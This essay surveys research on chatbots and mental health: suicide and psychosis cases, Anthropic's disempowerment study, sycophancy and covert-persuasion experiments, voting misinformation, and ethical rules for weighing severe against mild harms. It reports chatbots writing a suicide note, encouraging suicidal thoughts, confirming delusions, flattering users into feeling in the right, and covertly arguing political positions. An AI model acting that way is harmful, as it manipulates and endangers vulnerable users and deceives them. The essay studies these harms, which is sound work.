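Sophie Rottenberg, the subject of NPR's report, would probably have been in the 0.15%. She was a 29-year-old policy analyst who died by suicide in February 2025. She had told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts that she hid from her parents and therapist. ChatGPT advised her to seek professional help and gave her a crisis line number, but it later wrote the note she left for her parents. Her mother believes that without the chatbot, Rottenberg would have confided in other people and might still be alive. OpenAI's estimate would include Rottenberg whether or not her mother is right, and it would also include someone whom ChatGPT had persuaded to get help.

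### Heavy use

If chatbots cause some of this distress, we might expect the people who use them most to suffer most. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a joint project of OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. They ran classifiers over more than 3 million conversations to find emotional cues, such as users seeking support or expressing affection. They defined heavy users as people who ranked among the top 1,000 users of ChatGPT's voice mode on at least one day, and compared them with a random sample of voice users.

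Heavy users gave more emotional cues than the random sample, and for some cues more than twice as many. But a minority of the heavy users gave most of the cues. Of about 6,000 heavy users who spoke mostly English to ChatGPT, most triggered a typical classifier for these cues in fewer than 1% of their conversations. Only the top tenth triggered it regularly, a few of them in more than half of their conversations. Heavy use, like heavy spending on gambling, is therefore an imperfect sign of risk. Emotional cues are also a weak sign of harm, since seeking support from a chatbot may help a person.

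*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the project's other half, a randomised trial. The researchers recruited 2,539 people and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and 981 completed the study. They randomly assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

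Participants who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the month lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, used it more compulsively and socialised less with other people. Fang and colleagues report regression coefficients for daily time of 0.10 for emotional dependence and 0.04 for problematic use (both on five-point scales), 0.03 for loneliness (on a scale from 1 to 4) and −0.05 for socialising (on a scale from 0 to 5). Correlations give a better sense of the size of these effects. Phang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.22 between total use and the change in socialising, so use accounted for about 5% of the variation between people in that change.

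The larger problem is that the researchers randomised the type of chatbot and the topics but not how long people used them. Lonely people may use chatbots more. Participants who socialised less at the start of the trial went on to use ChatGPT slightly more (a correlation of −0.09), which is some evidence of this. Fang and colleagues still found the association with heavy use after adjusting for people's starting levels. But that adjustment does not account for events during the month, such as a breakup that left someone both lonelier and more inclined to talk to a chatbot.

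The study also had no comparison group without a chatbot. On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the four weeks and socialised slightly less. Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

The randomised comparisons are better evidence of cause, and they found small differences. After adjusting for time spent, people with the engaging voice scored 0.11 points lower on emotional dependence than people with text. This result is open to question because the voice group also talked for longer, 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4. If the voice itself kept them talking, adjusting for time removes part of its effect.

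*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* reports that later surveys have also linked heavier chatbot use with worse mental health, but a survey at one point in time can't show which causes the other. Psychiatrists have the same difficulty with psychosis. Sarma, a psychiatrist interviewed by UCSF (2026), calls it a "chicken and egg" problem because heavy chatbot use could be a symptom of psychosis rather than a cause, much as one of Sarma's patients takes a lot of showers when becoming unwell.

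Neither half of the project was designed to study rare severe harm. At OpenAI's rate, only one or two of the 981 participants would have shown signs of suicidal planning in a given week. Most participants also used the chatbot very little, averaging 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest users averaged under half an hour. The trial offers some evidence about emotional reliance among ordinary users but almost none about people who talk to a chatbot for hours every day.

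### What the chatbot does in these conversations

OpenAI's estimates describe users' states of mind. In *Who's in Charge?*, researchers at Anthropic and their colleagues (Sharma, McCain et al., 2026) instead rated what happened in the conversation, including what the chatbot did. They used Anthropic's own chatbot, Claude, to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for what they call "disempowerment", meaning that a person comes to hold false beliefs, makes value judgements that are not really their own, or acts against their own values.

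They rated each conversation's potential to do this as none, mild, moderate or severe. For false beliefs, a mild case might be a chatbot failing to correct a mistaken statistic. In a moderate case it validates a questionable belief, and in a severe case it confirms a delusion or supplies fabricated information. They also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting sending a message Claude wrote.

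| What the researchers found | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| User in a severely vulnerable state, such as an acute crisis | about 0.33% |
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Severe potential to distort value judgements | 0.01% to 0.1% |
| Severe potential to distort actions | 0.01% to 0.1% |
| Signs of beliefs actually distorted | 0.048% |
| Signs of actions actually distorted | 0.018% |

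At these rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs and 48,000 with signs of actual distortion. Sharma and colleagues think their figures for actual distortion are probably too low, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to tell it.

In the worst conversations, Claude told users that they were right about elaborate plots against them, or that they were prophets or divine beings. It usually built on beliefs the users already had, and in most of the patterns the researchers identified, the distortion grew as the conversation went on. The severe level also covers fabricated information, so the 0.076% is not an estimate of how often Claude confirms a delusion.

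The risk varied greatly by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment, as did about 5% of those on health. The rate for software development was below 1%, but software accounted for about 40% of all conversations. By Rose's arithmetic, if the rate for software were 0.5%, software would produce as many cases as a subject with an 8% rate and 2.5% of the conversations.

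The rates rose with the user's vulnerability, attachment and dependence, which suggests that some users are at much higher risk than others. But these are rates per conversation, so they do not measure how many people were affected, and they cannot be compared directly with OpenAI's rates per weekly user. A thousand bad conversations could come from a thousand people or from twenty people who each had fifty.

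Sharma and colleagues also found that moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 among conversations with user feedback. They could not tell whether Claude had changed or a different mix of people was giving feedback. Users gave moderate and severe cases a thumbs-up more often than average, so a company that relied on ratings to find this kind of harm would probably miss it.

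### Who develops delusions?

Medical records can identify patients whose illness chatbots seem to have worsened, if the notes mention it. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the notes of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They found 28 people (0.013%) whose psychosis had apparently worsened with chatbot use between December 2022 and April 2026.

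Seventeen of the 28 patients (61%) were having their first psychotic episode, compared with 18% of 17 other patients with psychosis who had used AI harmlessly. A safeguard that covered only people already known to have psychosis would therefore have missed most of these cases. Yet all but three of the 28 had previously taken psychiatric medication. The researchers judged that a chatbot had brought on new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three cases. In 18 cases it seemed to have amplified symptoms that were already there or emerging. Doctors may ask more questions about a patient's first episode than about later ones, which would make first episodes look more common among these cases than they are.

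OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a single week, from any cause. The 0.013% from Bergson and colleagues is the share of Vanderbilt mental health patients for whom staff recorded harm from a chatbot over more than three years. These measures are so different that comparing them means little, although Bergson and colleagues say their figure "converges" with OpenAI's.

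Researchers in Denmark screened the records of nearly 54,000 patients with mental illness and found cases in which chatbots seemed to have done harm, mainly by worsening delusions, according to NR Times' *AI chatbots may worsen mental illness, study warns* (2026). PsyPost reports that doctors there do not routinely ask about chatbots, so the records contain only the cases that patients happened to mention. The psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard, one of the researchers, called these cases "the tip of the iceberg". He is probably right that many more cases of harm went unrecorded, but benefits are likely to go unrecorded too. Some patients in the study used chatbots in ways that may have helped them, for instance to understand their symptoms, according to Aarhus University's *New research*.

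Chat logs offer more detail than medical notes. *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Dupré, 2026) reports on an analysis in which chatbots frequently reinforced delusional and even dangerous beliefs. The researchers chose users who were already delusional, so the logs can show how a chatbot responds to such people but not how many there are.

Another approach is to simulate the users. In *AI Psychosis*, Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) collected posts from 1,166 Reddit users who had posted at least 100 times in forums on topics such as paranoia and hallucinations. They gave a language model five posts from each person and told it to reply in that person's style. Each simulated user then had 34-turn conversations with GPT-5 and two smaller models. The researchers did the same for users of forums on topics such as cooking and engineering, matched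 to the first group by writing style and activity.

A classifier scored every turn from 0 to 1 for its resemblance to delusion-related posts. The scores of simulated users from the paranoia and hallucination forums rose over the conversation and were on average 233% higher than those of the comparison group, whose scores stayed level or fell. The rise was much smaller when the researchers adjusted the chatbot's replies based on the user's current score, which suggests that the replies contributed to the rise.

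The simulation included no real people. If real people responded in the same way, the risk would fall mainly on those who were already vulnerable, but a model told to imitate someone with paranoia may drift further into the role whatever the chatbot replies. The classifier's training labels came from the forum where each post appeared, and some of those forums are about daydreaming or feeling detached from oneself, which are not delusions. Two people who read 100 of the posts agreed with the forum-based label for only 80. Shimgekar and colleagues make no clinical claims from the results.

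### Lawsuits and incident counts

Lawsuits give the most detailed accounts of how chatbots might contribute to a death. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from telling his parents about them, according to Northeastern University's *For most mental health conditions, AI remains a liability, research finds*. OpenAI called the death "tragic" but denied responsibility. Several more families have since sued AI companies over suicides that followed long conversations with chatbots.

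A lawsuit can reveal chat logs and identify a failure that a company could then test for. But the number of lawsuits is a poor guide to the number of deaths, because a family has to find the conversations, believe the chatbot was to blame and be willing to go to court. Rottenberg's parents had nearly 1,800 pages of her conversations and decided not to sue.

Some people would die after using chatbots even if chatbots were harmless. More than 700,000 people die by suicide each year, or about 9 in every 100,000. If ChatGPT's users had the same rate, about 1,700 out of a billion would die by suicide in an average week, and some would have talked to ChatGPT about it. To show that chatbots increase suicides, researchers would have to compare the number of users who died by suicide with the number who would have done so anyway.

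News reports are also a poor basis for estimating rates. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* describes a review of 36 cases from the media. Most of the people were male, many used a chatbot for hours every day, and severe outcomes were disproportionately common among adolescents. Adolescents may be at higher risk, but a teenager's death is also more likely to make the news. Posts in online support groups are no better for estimating rates. In *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026) analysed 2,428 posts from two Reddit forums about AI dangers and chatbot addiction, where almost everyone has come to discuss a problem.

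Incident databases, which collect news reports of harm from AI, have the same biases. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) tried to use them to measure how often chatbots in the United States encourage suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or fail to discourage them. One database had two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. Of those twelve, six were about individual people, three were reports of safety tests, and three were summaries of many cases, one of them based on OpenAI's own estimate. Because of the summaries, the researchers' software estimated between 10,014 and 110,025 cases for 2025. In a second database, they found one individual case in 2024 and three in 2025 after removing summaries and duplicates.

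They also estimated the true number of such conversations at 2.4 million in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, by applying OpenAI's 0.15% to American users of all chatbots and multiplying by the rate at which ChatGPT had failed OpenAI's tests. These estimates are probably too high, because the tests deliberately use difficult conversations and OpenAI warns that the failure rates do not represent ordinary use. The estimates also count bad responses, most of which may have injured nobody. The estimated share of conversations that went badly fell from 60% to 33% between the two years, but the total rose because so many more people were using chatbots. The number of incidents can therefore rise even as chatbots become safer.

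### Do most cases come from flagged users?

A flagged user is someone whose messages a classifier marks as showing signs of a given risk. If 0.15% of users are flagged, most cases of harm will come from unflagged users unless flagged users are more than about 666 times as likely to be harmed (0.9985 / 0.0015).

| Users flagged in a week | Share of cases if R = 100 | Share of cases if R = 1,000 | Break-even R |
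|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07% (possible psychosis or mania) | 7% | 41% | 1,428 |
| 0.15% (suicidal planning) | 13% | 60% | 666 |
| 0.37% (any of the three signs, with no overlap) | 27% | 79% | 269 |

If the 0.15% had a relative risk of 18, like the biggest spenders in the Finnish gambling survey, they would account for less than 3% of cases.

Flagged users cannot account for most cases of a common harm. Their risk cannot exceed 100%, so the relative risk has a ceiling that depends on the share of unflagged users who are harmed. If more than about 0.15% of unflagged users suffer a harm in a week, they outnumber the harmed flagged users, even if every flagged user is harmed.

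Severe harms are different because some of them can only happen to people who are already in a particular state. For example, a chatbot can only worsen a suicidal crisis in someone who is having one. Suppose chatbots worsen the crises of 1,000 people in a week, out of a billion users, and the classifier has flagged 800 of them. The risk is then about 1 in 1,900 for flagged users and 1 in 5 million for everyone else, a relative risk of about 2,700. A relative risk above 666 is less demanding than it sounds, because for this kind of harm it only means that the classifier has flagged more than half of the people who are harmed.

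The other 200 people in this example are in a crisis that the classifier has missed, perhaps because they said little about it. Even if most cases came from unflagged users, this would not be the prevention paradox in Rose's sense, because the cases would not come from people at low risk. A developer would still have a reason to make the chatbot safer for everyone, since a safeguard that depends on the flag would not reach these people.

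Flagged users probably account for a large share of worsened suicidal crises, and possibly for most. Their share of delusion cases is harder to estimate, because most cases in the Vanderbilt records were first episodes, and some of those people may have shown no clear signs before the chatbot began to make them worse.

The break-even point also depends on the period over which flags are counted. A user flagged in October who comes to harm in December counts as unflagged in the December figures. If 2% of users were flagged at some point in a year and the developer counted all of them as high-risk, the break-even point would fall to 49.

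To settle the question, researchers would need to follow flagged and unflagged users over time. With users' consent, a company could link a sample of accounts to records of hospital admissions, suicide attempts and deaths. The unflagged sample would have to be very large. If 1 in 10,000 unflagged users came to severe harm in a year, a sample of 100,000 would contain about ten cases. Clinicians would also need to ask patients about chatbots routinely, because a record may not mention them simply because no one asked.

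Following users over time would show who comes to harm, but not whether the chatbot caused it. Chat logs matched to medical records could show whether symptoms or heavy use came first, and UCSF and Stanford researchers have begun a study that may help explain the link. A company could also give an improved model to a randomly chosen half of its users a few weeks early and compare how many in each half later needed emergency care. OpenAI, with a billion users, could detect differences too small to show up in a trial of 981 people.

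## What harm do chatbots spread thinly over many users?

People often don't notice mild harm from a chatbot, so researchers look for it by randomly assigning people to different chatbots and comparing the groups' average scores afterwards. They have done this for flattery and political persuasion. Recent tests for wrong information measure the chatbots' answers, but not how those answers affect readers.

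### Flattery

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to flatter users or agree with them when it should not. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 language models more than 11,000 requests for advice and descriptions of questionable behaviour. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In 2,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts, all chosen because other readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time.

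The researchers then ran three experiments on how this affects people. In two, participants imagined themselves in one of these conflicts and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. All participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they thought they were and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

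| Experiment | People | Effect of flattery on feeling in the right | Effect on willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying the reply's tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, varying whether the reply seemed to come from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

These are large effects for a single conversation, although they were much smaller when people discussed their own lives. But the experiments compared flattering replies with ones that disapproved of the user, so they can't separate flattery making people stubborn from criticism making them apologetic. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison and note that people often read neutral replies as approval.

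Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did build a neutral chatbot, using a second step to remove any affirming language from its replies. In one experiment with 1,099 people, participants who had a single conversation with a flattering chatbot did not blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who talked to the neutral one. Cheng and colleagues measured slightly different outcomes, but the result suggests that criticism produced a good part of the difference they found. If so, a developer would gain little by making a flattering chatbot neutral, and would need to make one that sometimes disagrees with users.

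In their main experiment, which lasted three weeks, they assigned 1,364 people to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations with it about personal matters. The flattered group ended up less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than the neutral group, averaging 5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale. The difference is 0.20 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's scores normally differ). A randomly chosen person from the neutral group would be more satisfied than one from the flattered group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if flattery had no effect.

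The flattered group also became almost as inclined to take personal problems to the chatbot as to friends and family. They did not spend less time with other people, and their wellbeing and intellectual humility were no different. Social satisfaction was an exploratory measure, one of many in the study, so another team should repeat that result before anyone relies on it.

The average user probably loses less than these participants did. Ibrahim and colleagues chose topics in which the user was considering something unwise, where flattery should do the most damage. They also instructed a 2024 version of GPT-4o to flatter. Newer models may flatter less, since OpenAI had to withdraw an especially flattering update to GPT-4o in 2025. However, 54.6% of people who tried all three styles preferred the flattering one, so companies have a commercial reason to keep some flattery.

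### Persuasion

Most experiments on AI persuasion pay people to discuss a political topic with a chatbot set up to change their minds. They measure the effect of such a conversation, but not how often people have one. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) measured both in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built their own chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began.

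For the next eight weeks, one group used a version that argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Two other groups used the ordinary version. At the end, one of those two groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds about the policy.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. In terms of votes on a payment of $1,500 a month, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points. The 1-point estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change.

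The chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the covert group never encountered the argument, even though the researchers had chosen a topic that was easy to introduce and added prompts about economics when exposure was low. But low exposure explains only part of the gap between the covert and open effects. Among people who did encounter the covert argument, Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.068 standard deviations, only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert arguments were also shorter, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open one.

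Timing may explain some of the rest, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, before it could fade. In another of their tests, a chatbot made people's views of social media 0.168 standard deviations more positive, but three weeks later the shift had shrunk to 0.101.

A company deciding what to test therefore has to multiply a persuasion score by how often persuasion happens. In late September 2026, six weeks before the midterm elections, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% were requests for a voting recommendation. A chatbot that raised politics more often would persuade more people but also be easier to catch. Even in this restrained experiment, people in the covertly persuaded group rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

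Persuasion also differs from flattery in who bears the harm. Someone whose opinion of basic income changes slightly may be no worse off, but many small shifts in the same direction could decide a close election, which would affect everyone, including people who never use chatbots. The same shifts would not change the winner of an election that isn't close, so the harm from persuasion does not grow steadily with the number of people persuaded.

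### Wrong answers about voting

In October 2026, a test of seven chatbots found that 13.9% of their answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated. According to Innovating for the Public Good's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026), 5.9% could have misled a voter into, for example, missing a deadline or trying to vote on the wrong day. The nonprofit's contractor took the questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions, so they resemble what people ask.

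Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to one in three voting questions, Copilot to one in four and ChatGPT to one in ten. Claude and Copilot have fewer users than ChatGPT or Google's search tools, so voters probably received wrong answers less than 13.9% of the time. Anthropic said that some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it got comparable results on the website, McQue (2026) reported for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*.

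Other tests gave different rates because they asked different questions and scored answers differently. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a test of four chatbots in which nearly 36% of election answers contained a factual error. Nix's *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (2026) describes another study in which nearly a third of voting answers were incomplete or outdated, but an incomplete answer may do no harm. The rates also change quickly. By 20 October, ChatGPT was drawing on voting information compiled with state and local officials, according to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026).

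None of these tests measured harm to voters. Suppose 10 million people each ask one question about how to vote, and 5.9% of them, or 590,000 people, get an answer that could mislead them. Most will check elsewhere, already know the right date, or would not have voted anyway. If 1 in 50 fails to vote because of the answer, 11,800 people lose their vote. To find the net harm, we would have to subtract the people whom a friend or an old web page would have misled instead. If those sources are wrong as often, the chatbot does no net harm.

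In this example the errors are spread over many people, but the harm falls on the few who lose their vote. An overall error rate can also hide a group that fares worse. The chatbots failed to answer 32% of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

### Can acceptable answers add up to serious harm?

Some researchers argue that small effects like these matter because they build up. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (October 2026), Li, Jiang and Liu imagine someone who repeatedly asks a chatbot whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic, plausible and within the rules, so a reviewer who checked the replies one at a time would find nothing wrong. Over many conversations, though, the chatbot learns which explanations the person accepts, keeps confirming them, and makes any other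 view harder to consider.

Li and colleagues are right that checking single replies cannot show that months of use are safe. This is a point of logic and needs no experiment. But it does not show that months of use are harmful, which would require several further steps:

| Step | Best evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated use changes people | The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues | Shown, for small effects |
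| The change grows with more use | Mixed results over three to eight weeks | Mostly not shown |
| The chatbot's replies shape what the user asks next, and so on in a loop | Research on social media | Analogy |
| Memory and personal tailoring make this loop tighter than on social media | Reasoning from how chatbots are designed | Hypothesis |
| The result is serious harm to many people | No direct measurement | Conjecture |

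The second step is the most important, and researchers have begun to test it. In the flattery trial, people felt increasingly understood by the chatbot over the three weeks, but their greater inclination to ask it for advice appeared early and persisted. Their certainty stayed flat or fell slightly. In the persuasion experiment, weekly surveys showed no clear growth over eight weeks. People whose usual topics gave the chatbot more openings received more than twice as many covert arguments as those with the fewest openings, but they were no more persuaded. Li and colleagues also report that an updated analysis of the four-week ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues found that the type of chatbot or conversation people were assigned had no significant effects.

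These studies lasted only weeks, and a slow change might take years to appear. They still make it less likely that harm grows in proportion to use.

The best evidence for the loop comes from social media. In one study that Li and colleagues cite, users who received approval for posts expressing moral outrage went on to express more of it. A chatbot's approval might work similarly, but the social media users were responding to an audience of other people, and the study measured what they wrote, not how angry they were. Li and colleagues say they use the comparison to identify mechanisms to investigate, not to prove that chatbots have the same effects.

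Small effects can add up in two ways. They can build up over time in one person, who may end up badly harmed, or they can stay small in each person and be large only in total. The person who gradually stops trusting anyone is an example of the first. If this happens to few users, it is a rare, severe harm that develops slowly, and a developer would look for it by following individual users over long periods. Losses that stay small would never be visible in any one user, and whether their total is serious depends on how one thinks such losses should be added.

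### What an average hides

Randomised experiments measure average effects, and an average cannot show whether a harm is spread thinly. Suppose a chatbot lowers users' average score on a test of judgement by 0.01 standard deviations. Everyone may have lost 0.01, which nobody would notice. Or 1% of users may have lost a full standard deviation while the rest lost nothing. Or 10% may have lost 0.2 while 5% gained 0.2 and the rest stayed the same. The average is the same in all three cases, but the harm is spread thinly over all users only in the first.

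Each person uses only one version of the chatbot, so nobody knows how that person would have scored with the other. Researchers can look for indirect signs, such as a wider spread of scores. If one version causes 1% of its users to lose a full standard deviation, the spread of scores among all that version's users grows by about 0.5%. An ordinary trial would need about 160,000 people in each group to detect the average loss reliably, and roughly twice as many to detect the wider spread.

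The distribution of harm also affects how many people end up in serious difficulty. Suppose scores for social satisfaction form a bell curve, and flattery lowered everyone's score by 0.20 standard deviations. The share of people below a cut-off that used to mark the least satisfied 2.3% would rise to 3.6%, an increase of more than half. This is why Rose cared about small shifts in a whole population. But if the entire loss fell on people who began with very good social lives, few of them would fall below the cut-off.

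Ibrahim and colleagues write that flattery can have lasting effects "even on the median user", but their experiment does not quite show that. The average loss of 0.19 points could mean that everyone lost 0.19, or that one person in ten lost 1.9 and the rest lost nothing. They found that the effects were no stronger in people with weaker social ties, more agreeable personalities or more trust in AI. Cheng and colleagues similarly found that most of the traits they measured made little difference, and concluded that almost anyone can be susceptible. Such checks can rule out large differences between the groups that researchers thought to compare, but not a vulnerable minority whom no one has yet learned to identify.

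The whole average shift in the persuasion experiment came from the 60% of people who encountered the covert argument, since the other 40% can't have been moved by an argument they never encountered.

Social media researchers have faced the same problem. For years they argued over whether social media makes teenagers slightly unhappier on average. In 2020, Ine Beyens and colleagues instead examined how each adolescent's momentary wellbeing varied with their own social media use. According to Li and colleagues' summary, the association was positive for some, negative for others, and small or absent for the rest. An average close to zero could therefore have hidden some teenagers doing worse and others doing better.

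That study did not prove that social media caused the changes, because a teenager might go online after a bad day. Researchers could avoid this problem with chatbots by randomly switching the same person between a flattering and a neutral version and comparing that person's scores. They would need many switches per person, since moods vary anyway and some people would seem harmed just by chance. The method also works only for effects that fade quickly. If flattery permanently changed someone's view of their marriage, switching back to the neutral version would not undo it.

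### Benefits belong in the same sum

Chatbots' benefits may be spread just as thinly as their harms. Velez and colleagues cite nine trials in which conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.45 standard deviations on average, a bigger effect than their own open conversation had. To be consistent, an evaluation should count persuasion that reduces false beliefs as well as persuasion that misleads. It should also treat the 0.45 with caution, because those trials, too, arranged the conversation, and someone who believes in a conspiracy may seldom ask a chatbot to argue against it.

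Chatbots also have more ordinary benefits. Li and colleagues mention research in which people felt less lonely just after using an AI companion. In the flattery trial, people felt better after talking to the flattering chatbot than others did after talking to the neutral one, although their general wellbeing was no higher. A developer who counted only the drop in social satisfaction would leave out these short-term benefits, much as gambling researchers have left out enjoyment.

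Counting benefits as well as harms makes it more important to know who is affected. Suppose a chatbot improves the judgement of 99% of its users by 0.02 standard deviations and lowers that of the other 1% by a full standard deviation. The average rises by about 0.01 standard deviations, so a company that looked only at the average would report a small benefit.

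## How should a few severe harms be weighed against many mild ones?

Suppose a chatbot has two faults and its developer has time to fix only one before release. The severe fault will take half a year of healthy life from each of 100 users. The mild fault will take 0.00001 of a healthy year, or about five minutes, from each of 10 million other users. In total, the severe fault will take 50 healthy years and the mild one 100. Philosophers and economists have proposed several rules for choices like this, and the rules lead to different choices.

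### Adding up the burden

The simplest rule is to prevent the largest total burden. When harm is uncertain, the developer multiplies each person's possible loss by its probability and adds up the results:

expected burden = sum of (*pᵢ* × *hᵢ*)

Here *pᵢ* is person *i*'s chance of harm and *hᵢ* is the healthy time that person would lose. Under this rule the developer should fix the mild fault, because 100 is more than 50.

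The main argument for adding up harms is that everyone's wellbeing matters equally. On this reasoning, if it matters to spare one person a loss, it matters *N* times as much to spare *N* people the same loss (Voorhoeve 2015, *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*). But people who refuse to add up harms also appeal to equality. *Each Counts for One* (Muñoz 2024) argues that equality does not settle the dispute, because "each person counts for one" does not imply that more people count for more. That conclusion requires a further assumption, such as that equal lives are interchangeable.

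Adding up harms is hardest to defend when the choice is between saving a young adult's life and sparing a huge number of people a mild headache. If harms add up, some number of headaches must outweigh the life. Oregon officials produced a similar result in 1990 when they ranked treatments for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, by cost-effectiveness. Their ranking put capping teeth ahead of treating potentially fatal appendicitis, and the public was outraged.

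The sum is also very sensitive to the size of the tiny loss. If each person loses two and a half minutes instead of five, the mild fault's total falls to about 48 and the developer should fix the severe fault. An error about the severe fault could also reverse the answer, but the developer would have to find 200 victims instead of 100, and careful follow-up can catch that kind of mistake. Nobody could catch an error of two and a half minutes, because even the full five-minute loss is too small to measure. If people's health over a year varies with a standard deviation of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, a trial would need about 1.6 billion people in each group to detect that loss, about 0.00001, reliably.

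### Extra weight for the worse off

Prioritarians think that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. One way to express this is to weight a small gain to a person with wellbeing *w* by 1/*w*ᵏ, where *w* is 1 in full health and *k* sets how much extra weight the worse off get. A small gain to someone at half of full health then counts double if *k* is 1 and eight times as much if *k* is 3. The value of a person's wellbeing is *w*¹⁻ᵏ / (1 − *k*), or log *w* when *k* is 1. This curve is concave, meaning it flattens as wellbeing rises.

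Suppose everyone would otherwise have had a full healthy year, so the severe fault leaves its victims with half of one. The weighted losses are:

| *k* | Weight of a small gain at half of full health | Severe fault | Mild fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no extra weight) | 1 | 50 | 100 |
| 1 | 2 | 69 | 100 |
| 2 | 4 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 8 | 150 | 100 |

A prioritarian should therefore fix the severe fault only if *k* is above 2. A value that high reflects a strong preference for the worse off, and a developer cannot determine from the data whether to adopt it.

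Even a strong preference doesn't solve the problem of the headaches. With *k* at 3, the mild fault comes first again once it affects more than 15 million people. Prioritarianism also gives a harm extra weight because the person is badly off, not because the loss is large. If the 10 million people were already at half of full health, their five minutes each would have a weighted total of about 800, compared with 150 for the severe fault.

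### Letting only comparable harms compete

The best-known case against adding up harms across people comes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's 1998 book *What We Owe to Each Other*. Equipment in a television station's transmitter room has fallen on Jones's arm and is giving him painful electric shocks. His colleagues can free him only by interrupting a World Cup broadcast for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thought they should free him at once rather than wait an hour for the match to end, however many people were watching.

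Scanlon's contractualism holds that an action is right if it follows a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. Each person may object only on their own behalf, and no single viewer's objection to missing part of a match compares with Jones's objection to the shocks. But Zhang (2024) points out in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation* that a theory that only compares one person with another has trouble explaining why we should save a hundred lives rather than one.

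Limited aggregation is a compromise that lets smaller harms add up only if they are close enough in size to the largest harm at stake. Voorhoeve tests whether a harm is close enough by imagining that the person facing it must choose between avoiding it and sparing a stranger the larger one. If it is morally permissible for that person to put themselves first, the smaller harm counts. For example, a person may save themselves from paraplegia rather than save a stranger's life, so enough cases of paraplegia can outweigh a death. No number of headaches can, because it is wrong to let a stranger die to avoid a headache.

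Many people seem to agree. In an online survey of 532 people, mainly philosophy students and subscribers to a philosophy mailing list, 63.9% gave this pair of answers. Another 31.2% thought that neither paraplegia nor headaches could outweigh a death, however many people had them, and 4.1% thought that both could. Voorhoeve warns that people interested in the question were probably overrepresented.

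Under limited aggregation, the developer should fix the severe fault, because everyone is obliged to give up five minutes to save a stranger from losing half a year. The same holds if the mild fault affects 10 billion people, or if each person loses ten minutes instead of five.

In *Comparing Harms*, Norcross (1997) attacked this kind of view with a chain of comparisons. One mild ankle sprain is worse than one mild headache, but surely not worse than a billion. In the same way, enough sprains are worse than a broken ankle, and so on up to some terrible mutilation that is worse than a death if enough people suffer it. If each comparison holds, some number of headaches is worse than a death.

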